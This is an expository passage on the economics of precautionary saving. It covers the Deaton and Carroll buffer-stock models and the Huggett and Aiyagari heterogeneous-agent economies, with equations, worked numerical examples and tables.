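With constant relative risk aversion, impatience makes the saver want its spending to fall by a fixed percentage each year, which is a larger amount the more it spends. A swing of 1.92 also matters less and less. Impatience therefore outweighs risk once the saver is rich enough, and wealth stops growing. For the exponential saver, neither effect changes with wealth, so whichever is larger at the start stays larger. At θ = 0.02, impatience would lower spending by 0.080 and risk would raise it by only 0.037, so wealth would drift down instead. In neither case is there a level that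 wealth approaches from both sides. (In Wang's model of a whole economy, the interest rate adjusts until the two effects cancel, and wealth then wanders with no tendency to return to any level.)

The size of the unexpected change in spending also explains why Schechtman and Escudero needed no restriction on the utility function at zero interest. A rich saver whose wealth earns nothing spreads a loss of 50 over so many years that spending hardly changes, so the effect of risk disappears even with exponential utility.

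They required marginal utility to fall roughly like some power of consumption when consumption is high. Constant relative risk aversion satisfies this restriction, since marginal utility is c^(−γ). Exponential utility violates it, because marginal utility falls faster than any power. Açıkgöz showed that it is enough for absolute risk aversion to tend to zero as consumption grows, which is a weaker condition. He also extended the result from independent income draws to incomes that move between a finite number of levels with almost any pattern of persistence.

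Açıkgöz found that a saver at the lowest of these income levels always runs down its assets, as long as it has some chance of moving to a higher level. Its income can only stay the same or rise, so it has nothing worse to prepare for. With a positive interest rate, this is true even at βR = 1. If the low income can last for several periods, a saver with any finite wealth has some chance of using it all up.

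These ceilings on wealth depend on a constant return. If returns are random, a long enough run of good years can push even an impatient saver's wealth past any level. Ma and colleagues proved that wealth can still have a stable long-run distribution if average returns do not compound too quickly.

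## Deaton's model: impatient savers who cannot borrow, 1989 to 1991

The mathematical work of the 1970s established that an impatient saver's wealth usually stays bounded, but gave little idea of how much such a saver would hold. Deaton used a computer to find out. He presented the results in a lecture in Munich in September 1989 and published them in *Econometrica* in 1991.

Deaton wanted to explain how American households could hold so little wealth and still keep their spending steadier than their income. The median household had about $1,000, not counting housing and pension rights. Nearly 30 percent of all consumption came from households without stocks, bonds or even a bank account. The usual models of lifetime saving predicted that people would hold substantial wealth at some ages and that their spending would not closely follow their income as they grew older, but it did. Deaton explained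 this by assuming that people would rather spend now than later, cannot borrow, and fear bad years.

### The spending rule

As before, the saver has cash on hand m, spends c and keeps m − c, which now cannot be negative. In the basic version, each year's income is an independent draw between a positive floor and a ceiling. The interest rate is r, with R = 1 + r, and the rate of time preference is δ, with β = 1/(1 + δ). Deaton assumed that δ is larger than r, so βR is less than 1.

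Because spending cannot exceed m, marginal utility cannot fall below u′(m). The Euler equation therefore becomes

u′(cₜ) = max{ u′(mₜ), βR Eₜ[u′(cₜ₊₁)] }

If the first term is larger, the last unit of cash is worth more now than it would be next year. The saver would like to borrow but cannot, so it spends everything. Otherwise the ordinary Euler equation holds. The expectation includes the chance that the borrowing limit will bind next year too.

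No exact formula solves this equation, so Deaton worked backwards from a last year of life, in which the saver spends everything. That determines how much a unit saved in the year before is worth, and so how much to spend that year. With βR below 1 and income bounded, repeating this step always leads to a single spending rule. Each calculation took 5 to 20 minutes on a personal computer of the time.

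Under this rule, the saver spends everything if its cash is below a threshold and saves part of any excess above it. For example, if income is 90 or 110 with equal probability, the interest rate is 5 percent, the rate of time preference is 10 percent and γ = 3, the threshold is about 97.

| Cash on hand | Spent | Kept | Cash next year if income is 90 | Cash next year if income is 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
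| 90 | 90 | 0 | 90 | 110 |
| 110 | 102 | 8 | 98 | 118 |
| 130 | 107 | 23 | 114 | 134 |
| 150 | 111 | 39 | 131 | 151 |
| 170 | 114 | 56 | 149 | 169 |

A saver with 90 saves nothing, even though the saver is prudent and next year may be just as bad. Next year will probably be no worse and may be better, so the last unit is worth about 25 percent more spent now than saved. Above the threshold, the saver saves a growing share of each extra unit. Spending here depends only on the sum of income and assets, so a saver with an income of 110 and no assets spends as much as one with an income of 90 and assets of 20.

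*The Income Fluctuation Problem with Capital Income Risk* (2018) proves that the same kind of threshold exists when returns are random and income can be in different states, although the threshold then depends on the state.

The last column of the table shows why cash on hand cannot grow forever. A good year raises it from 130 to 134 but from 150 only to 151, and a saver with 170 has less the next year even if income is 110. Cash on hand falls whenever income is lower than spending minus the interest on what the saver kept. As cash on hand grows, spending rises by more than interest does, until even the highest possible income cannot make up the difference, which happens at about 160 in this example. Deaton inferred the ceiling from his graphs and relied on Schechtman and Escudero for the proof.

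Eventually, a run of bad years also brings assets back to zero. From then on, what happened before has no effect on the saver's choices.

### Impatience as a holding cost

Grain merchants cannot bring grain back from a future harvest, just as this saver cannot spend its future income. If P(x) is the price at which people would eat the whole supply x, and there is no storage fee, the price of grain is

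pₜ = max{ P(xₜ), ((1 − d)/R) Eₜ[pₜ₊₁] }

This has the same form as the saver's equation.

| | Stored grain | Household wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Available now | Harvest plus grain in store | Income plus assets |
| Value of a unit | Price | Marginal utility |
| Lower limit on the stock | No negative inventories | No borrowing |
| Factor applied to next year's expected value | (1 − d)/R | βR |
| Why the factor is below 1 | Spoilage and interest | Impatience |

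Deaton was also studying grain with Laroque at the time, and the proof of the household's threshold comes from the appendix to a 1989 version of their paper on commodity prices.

At 5 percent interest and 10 percent time preference, βR is 1.05/1.10, or about 0.955. After interest, impatience therefore reduces the value of each unit saved by about 4.5 percent a year. The saver holds wealth only if it expects its marginal utility to be about 4.8 percent higher next year. The risk of a bad year raises expected marginal utility by that much when the saver has little wealth, but not when it has a lot.

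Holding wealth, however, involves no physical loss. It is a disadvantage only because the saver discounts the future at a rate δ above the interest rate r, and the disadvantage disappears if δ falls to r. A higher interest rate makes grain more expensive to hold, because the merchant could have earned interest on the money tied up in it. But it reduces the disadvantage of holding wealth, because wealth earns that interest and so, unlike grain, grows while it is held.

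The factor does not have to be below 1 every year, as Gouel and colleagues showed for grain. For savers, Ma and colleagues let both β and R vary and multiplied the values of βR over many years. They showed that there is a single best spending rule, even if the saver is patient for a while, as long as the expected value of this product shrinks in the long run and β and income meet some other conditions.

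### How far a small reserve goes

For his main simulation, Deaton drew 200 years of income from a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. He set the interest rate at 5 percent, the rate of time preference at 10 percent and γ at 3. The standard deviation of consumption was 4.9, about half that of income, even though assets were usually below 10, or about five weeks' income. The saver held some assets in most years but repeatedly ran out.

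Saving limited rises in consumption more reliably than falls. Savers can always put part of a windfall aside, so their spending never rises very far. But if a bad year comes when they have no assets, their spending has to fall by as much as their income. Consumption therefore had sharp drops and no comparable peaks, the reverse of the price spikes in the grain model.

In such a year the saver would pay a high interest rate for a loan. In the example with incomes of 90 and 110, a saver with 90 and no assets would accept a rate of about 31 percent on a small one-year loan. Deaton (1992), in *Household Saving in LDCs* (less developed countries), found that with normally distributed income, the rate the saver would pay reached 30 percent about once every twenty years and could go well above 100 percent. He then added a moneylender who would lend up to 10 at 25 percent. The saver rarely borrowed,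 but its worst drops in spending became much smaller, and it held fewer assets because it needed them less.

Prudence and the amount of risk determine the size of the reserve. Deaton noted that with quadratic utility, the saver would hold assets much less often. If the risk were larger, for example because the saver might lose their job, assets could run out very rarely.

A poor farmer is unlikely to solve the Euler equation, so Deaton also tried a simple rule: spend all cash on hand up to 100 and 30 percent of anything above that. A saver following this rule was almost exactly as well off as under the best rule. Spending all income as it arrived was clearly worse, but a saver doing this would make a single payment of only about 10 to learn the best rule. The worst policy he tried was never to spend more than 100. A saver following it never spends the interest, and wealth can grow without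 limit, which for someone this impatient is worse than having no reserve at all.

The figure of 10 is surprisingly low, and Deaton acknowledged that such calculations match neither intuition nor how seriously farmers and governments in poor countries take the problem. His income process is also fairly mild, with income falling below 80 in only about one year in 44.

### When bad years come in runs

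Independent draws may suit a farmer who depends on the weather, but most people's good and bad years are connected. Deaton therefore let income follow

yₜ − 100 = φ(yₜ₋₁ − 100) + εₜ

where ε is a new shock each year with a standard deviation of 10, and φ is the share of last year's deviation from 100 that remains. If φ is 0.7 and income was 20 below average last year, it will be 14 below average this year, plus or minus the new shock. If φ is negative, bad years tend to follow good ones, as with some tree crops. He used 2 percent interest, 5 percent time preference and γ = 2.

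| Persistence of income (φ) | Standard deviation of income | Standard deviation of consumption | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 10.2 | 5.1 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 13.3 | 10.4 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 27.5 | 25.9 | 0.94 |

These figures are approximate because they come from simulated histories. At φ = 0.9, for instance, the income process implies a standard deviation of 22.9, but the simulated incomes happened to vary more.

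The pattern is still clear, though it may seem backwards because long slumps are more dangerous than short ones. To get through a long slump, a saver needs a much larger stock and has to hold it for longer. An impatient saver would rather spend sooner, so it forgoes most of this protection. A saver that has already run out of assets also cannot prepare for the bad years it now expects, and has to live through them on its income.

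The spending rule now depends on income as well as cash on hand. If φ is positive, a good year makes more good years likely, so the saver spends more out of the same amount of cash. If φ is negative, the tree-crop farmer should save part of a good harvest for the poorer one that is likely to follow.

### When every change is permanent

In the limiting case, changes in income are permanent. Deaton multiplied income each year by a random factor z, drawn independently each time, so that yₜ₊₁ = zyₜ. The logarithm of income is then a random walk, with no tendency to return to an average.

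Suppose that a saver with constant relative risk aversion has no assets and is about to spend its whole income. One more unit of spending is worth yₜ^(−γ). If it saves that unit instead and then spends its whole income next year too, the unit is worth

βR Eₜ[yₜ₊₁^(−γ)] = yₜ^(−γ) βR E[z^(−γ)]

It should therefore save nothing if βR E[z^(−γ)] is below 1. Now let the logarithm of z be normal with mean g and standard deviation σ. These are the average yearly change in log income and the spread of that change. Then E[z^(−γ)] = exp(−γg + γ²σ²/2), and the logarithm of βR is approximately r − δ. Taking logarithms of the whole condition gives

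r − δ − γg + γ²σ²/2 < 0

and dividing by γ,

(r − δ)/γ + γσ²/2 < g

The left side is roughly how fast the saver would like its spending to grow. The first term is the effect of impatience and the second the effect of prudence. If income grows faster than their sum, the saver would like to borrow against future income. Since it cannot, it spends everything it earns.

At r = 2 percent, δ = 5 percent and γ = 2, the first term is −1.5 percent. If σ is 0.10, the second term is 1 percent, so the saver wants its spending to fall by 0.5 percent a year. With income growing at 2 percent a year, it saves nothing. It would save if σ were above about 0.19.

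A saver can meet this condition without being impatient in the sense that βR < 1. If r = δ (so βR = 1), γ = 2, σ = 0.10 and g = 2 percent, the left side is 1 percent and the saver holds nothing. A saver with βR = 1 accumulated without limit when income did not grow.

Once assets reach zero, they stay there. After a bad year the saver is poorer, but it expects income to grow from the new level at the same rate as before, so it faces the same choice relative to its income. It never expects income to dip and then recover, so it sees no temporary shortfall for a reserve to cover. Even if its income is very risky and it is very prudent, building a reserve large enough to make a difference would mean giving up too much spending now.

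Deaton proved that a saver with no assets would continue to have none. In every simulation, from many starting points, savers who began with assets ran out after a few periods, and he conjectured that this was generally true. He could not prove it, because he could not rule out some pattern of income growth that would keep a saver's cash permanently above the threshold.

Twenty years later, Carroll (2009), in *Precautionary Saving and the Marginal Propensity to Consume Out of Permanent Income*, proved most of the conjecture. A saver who faces risk or a borrowing limit spends a larger share of each extra unit than one who faces neither, and this gives a minimum for how quickly it uses up its assets. If a is the ratio of its assets to its income, then as long as it has any assets,

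aₜ₊₁ < aₜ (βR)^(1/γ)/zₜ₊₁

For γ above 1, Deaton's condition guarantees that the factor multiplying aₜ is below 1 on average. In the example with σ = 0.10, the ratio is expected to fall by at least about 3 percent a year, so assets have no positive lower bound. Carroll pointed out that this does not guarantee that assets reach zero by any particular date, because a long series of falls in income could keep the ratio up. But the product of many such factors shrinks to zero with probability one, so the saver's cash eventually falls below the threshold.

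### From one household to a country

Total household income in the United States is close to a random walk with upward drift, but fast growth in one quarter tends to be followed by fast growth in the next. Deaton simulated a single household with this kind of income, in which booms and slumps tended to last. The household spent everything during booms because it expected its income to keep rising. When a slump began, it started to save, since its income was still fairly high but about to fall. When the next boom began, it spent all its savings at once. Actual national saving does the opposite, falling in slumps and rising in booms. A nation's saving therefore cannot be modelled as the saving of one household that receives the average income and cannot borrow.

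Individual incomes behave differently from the average. Much of the year-to-year change in a household's income is temporary, such as a bonus or a few weeks without work, and some is permanent. The temporary changes again give the household a reason to hold a reserve. Deaton set interest at 2 percent, time preference at 5 percent, γ at 2 and income growth at 2 percent a year, and found that a household's consumption growth had a standard deviation of 0.13, compared with 0.17 for its income growth.

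This household's consumption growth was also negatively correlated with its income growth the year before. Hall and Mishkin had found this correlation in American data and attributed it to a minority of consumers who simply spent their income. In Deaton's simulation, it came from a household that was planning ahead as well as it could.

The result depends on how uncertain income is. An estimate from American survey data put the standard deviation of yearly income shocks at 0.235, but Deaton used 0.15 because he thought survey errors had inflated the estimate. If the higher figure were right, most American earners would save so much early in their working lives that a ban on borrowing would hardly affect them.

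He then simulated 1,000 households whose incomes shared a small common component. Each household often had no assets, but the group as a whole always had some, and total saving rose in good times, as it does in reality. But the reserves did little to smooth total consumption, because households could not average away the shocks they had in common. Total consumption growth had a standard deviation of 0.0114, compared with 0.0125 for total income growth.

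Deaton did not think everyone saved this way. He suspected that more patient people, who accumulate a great deal over their lives, were a minority but held a disproportionate share of wealth. His model also left out houses and pensions, which most American households accumulated.

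## Carroll's model: a target ratio of wealth to income, 1992 to 2009

Deaton's savers kept running out of money, partly because they could get by without savings. In his main simulation, income rarely fell more than 20 percent below average, so a saver with no assets could still live on that year's earnings. In *The Buffer-Stock Theory of Saving*, Carroll (1992) modeled impatient savers who occasionally had no income at all, and he dropped Deaton's ban on borrowing. These savers never ran out of money, and their wealth tended to return to a particular multiple of their income.

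### A year without income

Carroll looked for years of near-zero income in the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which had followed a large sample of American households since 1968. For 1,238 households over ten years, he compared each year's income with the household's average. Income included a spouse's earnings and benefits such as unemployment insurance, but not returns on savings. In 81 of the 12,380 yearly records, or 0.65 percent, income was below a tenth of the average. Leaving out the self-employed and people whose marital status had changed lowered the share to 0.30 percent. Carroll did not think these were survey errors, because a job loss, injury or illness usually came with the drop or just before it. In his model, income falls to zero with a probability of 0.5 percent a year and recovers afterwards.

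Because of that one chance in 200, the model doesn't need a ban on borrowing. Under constant relative risk aversion with γ of at least 1, utility falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. A saver who might earn nothing in the last year of life will therefore enter that year with some wealth. Income might also be zero the year before, so the saver will enter that year with enough to consume some and save the rest for the last year. The same argument works back to the first year. The saver therefore always has more assets than debts, even if banks are willing to lend.

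A guaranteed income moves this limit. If the saver were guaranteed at least 10 a year and the interest rate were 4 percent, its debt could approach 250, because it could pay the interest even in the worst case. Carroll argued that the saver would otherwise behave much as before.

### Fear against impatience

Income in this model is permanent income multiplied by a temporary shock. Permanent income grows by a factor G each year and is also subject to a permanent shock. Each kind of shock appeared to have a standard deviation of about 0.15 in the household data, but Carroll used 0.10 to allow for survey errors.

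With constant relative risk aversion, the ratio of a saver's cash on hand to permanent income determines what fraction of that income the saver spends. Someone with a permanent income of 40,000 and 60,000 in cash spends exactly twice as much as someone with 20,000 and 30,000.

Carroll's savers are impatient in the sense that, if their income were certain, they would borrow against it. As in Deaton's model, a saver who faces no risk wants its spending to grow at a rate of about (r − δ)/γ. Growth impatience means that income grows faster than this or, in exact terms, that the absolute patience factor

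Þ = (Rβ)^(1/γ)

is smaller than G. (Þ is the Old English letter thorn.) Carroll's main example has r = 0, δ = 10 percent and γ = 3, so without risk the saver would want its spending to fall by about 3.3 percent a year, while its income grows by 2 percent.

Risk adds a second term. If shocks to spending are lognormal,

expected growth of spending ≈ (r − δ)/γ + (γ/2) × variance of spending growth

Only the second term depends on wealth. A saver with little wealth has to cut its spending sharply after a bad draw, so the variance is large. To guard against this, it spends less now, which leaves more room for spending to grow later. The second term grows without limit as wealth shrinks towards zero, and almost disappears when wealth is very large.

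At one level of wealth between these extremes, the two terms add up to the growth rate of income. In Carroll's example, fear has to add about 5.3 percentage points to raise −3.3 percent to 2 percent. This level is the saver's target wealth, the ratio of wealth to permanent income that the saver expects to stay the same from one year to the next. Fear outweighs impatience when wealth is below the target, so the saver builds up wealth faster than income grows. The ratio falls when wealth is above the target because impatience is then stronger.

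The saver's spending rule brings the ratio back. Suppose a saver at its target receives an extra unit of wealth. It spends a share of this unit, the marginal propensity to consume (MPC), and keeps the rest, which earns interest while income also grows. Next year, the ratio is still above the target by about

(R/G)(1 − MPC)

Without risk, the MPC would be 1 − Þ/R, and the expression would equal Þ/G. Risk raises the MPC, so less of the gap remains. If Þ is below G, the gap therefore shrinks every year on average, although income shocks keep pushing individual savers away from the target.

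Carroll proved this only approximately, and only for a case without permanent shocks. He thought growth impatience was necessary for a target but probably not sufficient. *Theoretical Foundations of Buffer Stock Saving* (Carroll and Shanker, 2025) gives exact conditions.

### How large the target is

The model has no exact solution, so Carroll used a computer to work backwards from the last year of life, as Deaton had. The spending rules for savers with ten and forty-nine years left were almost identical, so an impatient saver does not need to expect a very long life to behave this way.

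In the main example, the target is 0.44 years' income. The table shows how it changes when a single assumption changes. The middle value in each row is the one in the main example.

| Assumption | Values | Target, in years' income |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of zero income | 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% | 0.26, 0.44, 0.56 |
| Standard deviation of temporary shocks | 0, 0.10, 0.15 | 0.42, 0.44, 0.46 |
| Standard deviation of permanent shocks | 0, 0.10, 0.15 | 0.39, 0.44, 0.57 |
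| Growth of income | 0%, 2%, 4% | 0.60, 0.44, 0.37 |
| Rate of time preference | 5%, 10%, 15% | 0.54, 0.44, 0.38 |
| Relative risk aversion (γ) | 1, 3, 5 | 0.06, 0.44, 0.88 |

(The interest rate is zero in the main example. Raising it to 4 percent raises the target to 0.53.)

The rare loss of all income matters more than ordinary ups and downs in income. Carroll kept average income the same when he changed the chance of zero income, so the rise from 0.26 to 0.56 reflects risk alone. At a meeting to discuss the paper, Martin Baily objected that people often plan badly for rare disasters, citing the market for flood insurance. Carroll replied that people plan incorrectly for such risks but do not ignore them altogether.

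The target in the main example is about five months' income, which falls within the four to six months recommended by a financial planning guide that Carroll quoted. This agreement is weak evidence for the model, since he chose γ = 3 after some experimentation, rejecting 5 because it made people save more than he thought reasonable.

He also worked out what happens if the chance of a year without income suddenly rises from 0.5 to 1 percent. Spending drops at once and saving jumps, because the saver now needs another 12 percent of a year's income in reserve. As the reserve fills, spending recovers and saving falls back, though to a slightly higher rate than before. Stephen Zeldes, another economist at the meeting, pointed out that the savers in this exercise never expected the risk to change. More realistic savers would allow for that possibility in advance.

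### Spending grows as fast as income

In the usual mathematical versions of the permanent income hypothesis, tastes and the interest rate determine how fast spending grows. The timing of income has no effect on that growth, because people who expect a raise borrow or save less now. In *Buffer-Stock Saving and the Life Cycle/Permanent Income Hypothesis* (1997), Carroll emphasised that target savers' spending instead grows, on average, as fast as their labour income, whatever their tastes.

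Because people have a target ratio of wealth to income, their spending must grow as fast as their income in the long run. If it grew more slowly forever, wealth would keep rising relative to income, and if it grew faster, wealth would run out. Impatience slows the growth of spending, but impatient people also hold less wealth than patient ones, which makes them more fearful, and that fear speeds up the growth of their spending by just enough to offset the effect of impatience.

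To keep its wealth at a fixed multiple of a growing income, the saver has to add to it every year. The saving rate at the target is therefore roughly the growth rate of income times the target. In Carroll's main example, income grows by 2 percent a year and the target is 0.44, so the saving rate is about 0.9 percent of labour income. If income grows by 4 percent instead, the target falls to 0.37, but the saving rate rises to 1.5 percent.

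This prediction makes it hard to measure how willing people are to postpone spending. Carroll and Toche (2009), in *A Tractable Model of Buffer Stock Saving*, describe a group of countries that have the same income growth but different interest rates. Higher interest encourages people to postpone spending, which makes spending grow faster. But it also leads them to hold more wealth, which reduces their need to save as a precaution and slows spending growth by the same amount. An economist comparing the countries would therefore find that interest rates had no effect on spending growth, and might wrongly conclude that people are unwilling to postpone spending.

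Carroll and Summers found in 1991 that consumption and income grow at similar rates, across countries and over periods as short as five years. Robert Hall, commenting on the 1992 paper, did not accept this as support for the new model. He argued that the same events affect both, and that Carroll had not worked out how closely the two would move together in a whole economy of conventional savers.

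The evidence on unemployment was also mixed. Using American surveys, Carroll found that people saved more when many of them expected unemployment to rise, even after he accounted for their expectations about their own income. But spending also grew more slowly in such periods, while according to the model it should drop at once and then grow faster. He suggested that people cut their spending gradually. Zeldes thought the survey answers might simply reflect lower expected income, in which case the conventional theory would also predict more saving.

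### A version with a formula

Carroll and Toche simplified the problem until they could solve for the target exactly. Their saver has a job and faces only one risk, a probability q each year of losing all labour income for good. They suggested that the model could also describe a country that depends on one export, or a firm that might lose a line of business.

Let this year's income be 1, and let it grow by a factor of *G* each year for as long as the job lasts. After spending *c*, the saver has assets of *a*.

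First, after losing its job, the saver lives on its assets and faces no further risk. It wants its spending to grow by the factor Þ, which it can achieve by spending a share 1 − Þ/R of its wealth each year. Its assets have grown to Ra by then. Measured against the income of G it would have had, its spending is

cᵤ = (R/G − Þ/G)a

Second, the Euler equation has to hold. At the target, a saver who keeps its job spends the same share of its income next year, so

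c^(−γ) = βR[(1 − q)(Gc)^(−γ) + q(Gcᵤ)^(−γ)]

Multiplying by c^γ and rearranging gives c/cᵤ = P, where

P = {[(Þ/G)^(−γ) − (1 − q)]/q}^(1/γ)

P is the ratio of spending with a job to spending after losing it at which fear exactly offsets impatience.

Third, assets have to grow as fast as income. Next year, a saver who keeps its job has assets of (R/G)a + 1 − c relative to its income. This equals a if

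c = 1 + (R/G − 1)a

Substituting the first and third results into c = Pcᵤ gives the target:

a = 1/[P(R/G − Þ/G) − (R/G − 1)]

The calculation below uses R = 1.04, G = 1.03, γ = 2 and q = 0.005. The third column shows the saver's spending after a job loss, as a share of what it would have been with the job.

| β | Þ | Spending after job loss | Target assets, in years' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.967 | 19% | 2.8 |
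| 0.96 | 0.999 | 27% | 7.4 |
| 0.99 | 1.015 | 38% | 18 |
| 1.01 | 1.025 | 58% | 64 |

At β = 1.01, the saver cares slightly more about next year than about this one but still has a finite target. The target grows without limit as β approaches G²/R, or about 1.02, where Þ equals G. P is then 1, so the saver would accept no drop in spending after losing its job.

These targets are much larger than the 0.44 years in Carroll's earlier example, mainly because the loss is permanent. In Deaton's model, a saver whose income changes were all permanent held no assets. That saver always had some income left to live on, whereas this one would have only its assets after the loss.

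The formula also shows how the two forces change with wealth. If β = 0.96 and the saver spends exactly enough to keep its assets at a given multiple of its income, the Euler equation determines how fast the saver would want its spending to grow if it keeps its job.

| Assets, in years' income | Spending after job loss | Growth of spending the saver would want |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 106% |
| 3 | 12% | 17% |
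| 5 | 19% | 6.5% |
| 7.4 | 27% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 36% | 1.6% |
| 20 | 66% | 0.2% |

Suppose income grows by 3 percent. A saver with assets worth three years' income wants its spending to grow much faster than its income, so it should spend less now and build up its assets. If its assets are worth ten years' income, it wants slower spending growth, so it should spend more now.

The return to the target can be slow. Near the target, a saver with β = 0.96 closes about 6 percent of the gap each year and needs about 11 years to close half of it. At β = 0.90, closing half the gap takes between four and five years. More patient savers have a higher target and approach it more slowly.

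Doubling the risk of job loss to 1 percent raises the target at β = 0.96 from 7.4 to 10.3 years' income. Some of this increase is not strictly precautionary, because the higher risk also lowers the saver's expected lifetime income. Carroll and Toche isolated the precautionary part by letting income grow faster for people who keep their jobs, so that expected income stays the same. The target then rises only to 9.2. They noted that if the risk is large enough, the faster growth can lower the target.

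As q approaches zero, the target shrinks towards zero, but the saver still won't borrow, because even a minute risk of losing everything is enough to prevent it. If q were exactly zero, a saver with no assets would spend about four times its income in the first year, borrowing about three-quarters of that amount.

### A finite ratio with a growing amount

The target is a multiple of income, so in money terms it grows as income grows. At β = 0.96, a saver who earns 50,000 aims for about 370,000. After 23 years of 3 percent income growth, the saver earns almost 100,000 and aims for almost 740,000. Once the saver reaches the target, the ratio stops rising, but the saver keeps adding to their assets as long as they keep their job.

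This is why the savers with β = 0.99 and 1.01 can have a target even though βR is above 1. Chamberlain and Wilson's result still applies to them. Their spending and wealth, measured in money, grow without limit, but no faster than their income.

A raise has a similar effect. Suppose a saver earns 100 and has its target assets of 44. A permanent raise to 110 leaves the target ratio at 0.44, but the saver's assets are now only 0.40 of its income. It needs another 4.4, so it does not spend the whole raise at once. In simulations under a wide range of plausible assumptions, Carroll found that people immediately spend between 75 and 92 percent of a permanent increase in income. Their spending rises by the full amount of the increase once they have rebuilt their reserve.

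Slower growth raises the ratio. With the other numbers in the formula unchanged and β = 0.96, it changes as follows.

| Yearly growth of income | Target assets, in years' income |
|---|---|
| 3% | 7.4 |
| 2% | 9.7 |
| 1% | 16 |
| 0% | 145 |

When income does not grow, growth impatience requires Þ to be below 1, or equivalently βR below 1. Here βR is 0.9984, so the saver is only just impatient enough to have a target. Carroll expected the same thing within a single life. Young people whose pay is rising quickly may hold only a small reserve, then accumulate much more as their pay levels off and retirement approaches.

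A saver with a lower target ratio can eventually want more wealth than one with a higher ratio. Suppose two savers both earn 100 today. The one with no income growth aims for about 14,500 and keeps that target. The one with 3 percent growth aims for about 740 now, but its target grows with its income and, if it keeps its job, will pass the other's after a little over a century.

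## Many savers at once: how returns fall as wealth piles up, from 1993

Deaton and Carroll fixed the interest rate and asked what one household would do. That works for a single household, whose savings are too small to affect the rate. But if every household in a country builds up a reserve, their savings must be lent to households that want to borrow or invested in machines and buildings. The more households save, the lower the return, and a lower return makes everyone more willing to spend.

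Economists study this with models of very many savers, each too small to affect the interest rate. In the simplest versions, the savers have the same preferences, but their incomes vary independently. Some lose jobs while others find them, so total income stays steady even though each saver's income varies. Savers can't buy insurance against a loss of income, so they can protect themselves only by holding assets.

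Models with many such savers are known as Bewley economies. Around 1980, Truman Bewley studied a version in which money was the only asset. If people want to hold more money than exists, prices fall until the existing money is worth as much as they want to hold. Friedman had argued that money should ideally yield a return equal to people's rate of time preference. Bewley found in 1983 that there may be no equilibrium at that return, because savers would want an unlimited amount of money and no price level could make the existing money worth that much.

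### Loans between households

*The Risk-Free Rate in Heterogeneous-Agent, Incomplete-Insurance Economies*, a working paper by Huggett (1990) that he revised and published in 1993, describes an economy in which households can only lend to each other. One household's asset is another's debt, so however cautious people are, total net wealth is always zero and only the interest rate can adjust.

In the extreme case, nobody may borrow, so nobody can lend and every saver holds zero assets. The interest rate then has to be low enough that nobody wants to save. At 5 percent interest, a saver from Deaton's model with an income of 90 or 110, a time preference of 10 percent and γ = 3 would put aside 8 when income is 110 and assets are zero. For this saver to choose to save nothing, βR has to fall to about 0.71, which means an interest rate of −22 percent.

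Huggett allowed some borrowing. Each household in his model earns 1 when employed and 0.1 when not, and unemployment lasts 17 weeks on average. With full insurance, the interest rate would equal the rate of time preference, about 4 percent a year. The table gives the rates he calculated without insurance.

| Most a household can owe | Interest rate, γ = 1.5 | Interest rate, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months' average income | −7.4% | −23% |
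| 9 months' | 1.2% | −4.5% |
| 14 months' | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| 18 months' | 3.5% | 2.4% |

A tighter borrowing limit lowers the interest rate because savers find fewer borrowers and because everyone has more reason to save when they can borrow less in an emergency.

Huggett wanted to explain why safe American debt paid an average real return of only about 0.8 percent between 1889 and 1978. Some of his model economies come close to this figure, but their interest rates depend heavily on the credit limit he assumed. He noted that not every plausible limit puts the rate dramatically below 4 percent, and that a theory of what sets the limit would help.

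### Why the return ends up below time preference

Huggett's rates are all below the rate of time preference. *Notes on Aiyagari (1994)* derives this by averaging the Euler equation over all savers. For a single saver,

u′(cₜ) = βR Eₜ[u′(cₜ₊₁)] + μₜ

where μ is zero unless the borrowing limit binds, and positive if the saver would like to borrow more but can't. In a steady state, individual savers get richer and poorer but in effect trade places, so average marginal utility is the same every year. If λ̄ is this average and μ̄ is the average of μ,

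λ̄ = βR λ̄ + μ̄

As long as some savers are at their limit, μ̄ is positive, so βR must be below 1.

The models of single savers assumed that people were impatient enough to make βR < 1. With many savers, the market return adjusts so that βR < 1 in a steady state, whatever β is. If everybody became more patient, they would try to save more, and the return would fall until they stopped. A single saver with β = 0.99 would accumulate without limit at 4 percent interest, but in a steady state a whole population of such savers would have to earn less than about 1 percent.

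### Aiyagari's diagram

Total wealth can grow if households can also invest in production. Aiyagari (1993), in *Uninsured Idiosyncratic Risk and Aggregate Saving*, let savers own the machines and buildings that firms use. Total capital K and labour L produce output Y = K^α L^(1−α), and a share d of the capital wears out each year. Competing firms use capital up to the point where one more unit adds just enough output to pay for wear and interest. The interest rate r is therefore

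r = αY/K − d

With labour fixed, each extra machine adds less output than the one before, so r falls as capital grows.

Aiyagari's diagram plots the interest rate on the vertical axis and wealth per person on the horizontal axis. One curve shows the average wealth that savers want at each interest rate. At low rates, they run their wealth down to the borrowing limit. At higher rates, they generally want more. As the interest rate approaches the rate of time preference, the curve extends indefinitely to the right, because savers would accumulate wealth without limit if the two rates were equal (βR = 1).

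The other curve shows how much capital firms want to use at each interest rate. It slopes downwards, approaching −d as capital grows, because a machine that adds almost nothing to output still wears out. The curves cross at an interest rate below the rate of time preference, where savers want to own exactly as much capital as firms want to use.

A horizontal line at the rate of time preference represents savers with full insurance, who would willingly hold any amount of wealth at that rate. This line crosses the firms' curve at a smaller amount of capital than the uninsured savers' curve does. The distance between the two crossings is the extra capital that people hold because they cannot insure their incomes.

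Just below the rate of time preference, savers want to hold more capital than firms can use, and just above −d, firms want more than savers will hold, so the curves must cross somewhere in between. Nakajima (2007), in *Note on the Heterogeneous Agent Model*, starts a computer search from these two rates. The program tries an interest rate between them, calculates how much savers would hold, and lowers the rate if that is more than firms want or raises it if it is less.

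The supply and demand curves for capital can also cross more than once. Walsh and Young (2025), in *Equilibrium Multiplicity in Aiyagari and Krusell-Smith*, found hundreds of examples by solving the model with random parameters. In these cases, the same savers and technology can produce either a high return with less capital or a low return with more. But they found this only when income could fall disastrously and at least about 19 percent of capital wore out each year, compared with Aiyagari's figure of 8 percent.

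### How much precaution adds to saving

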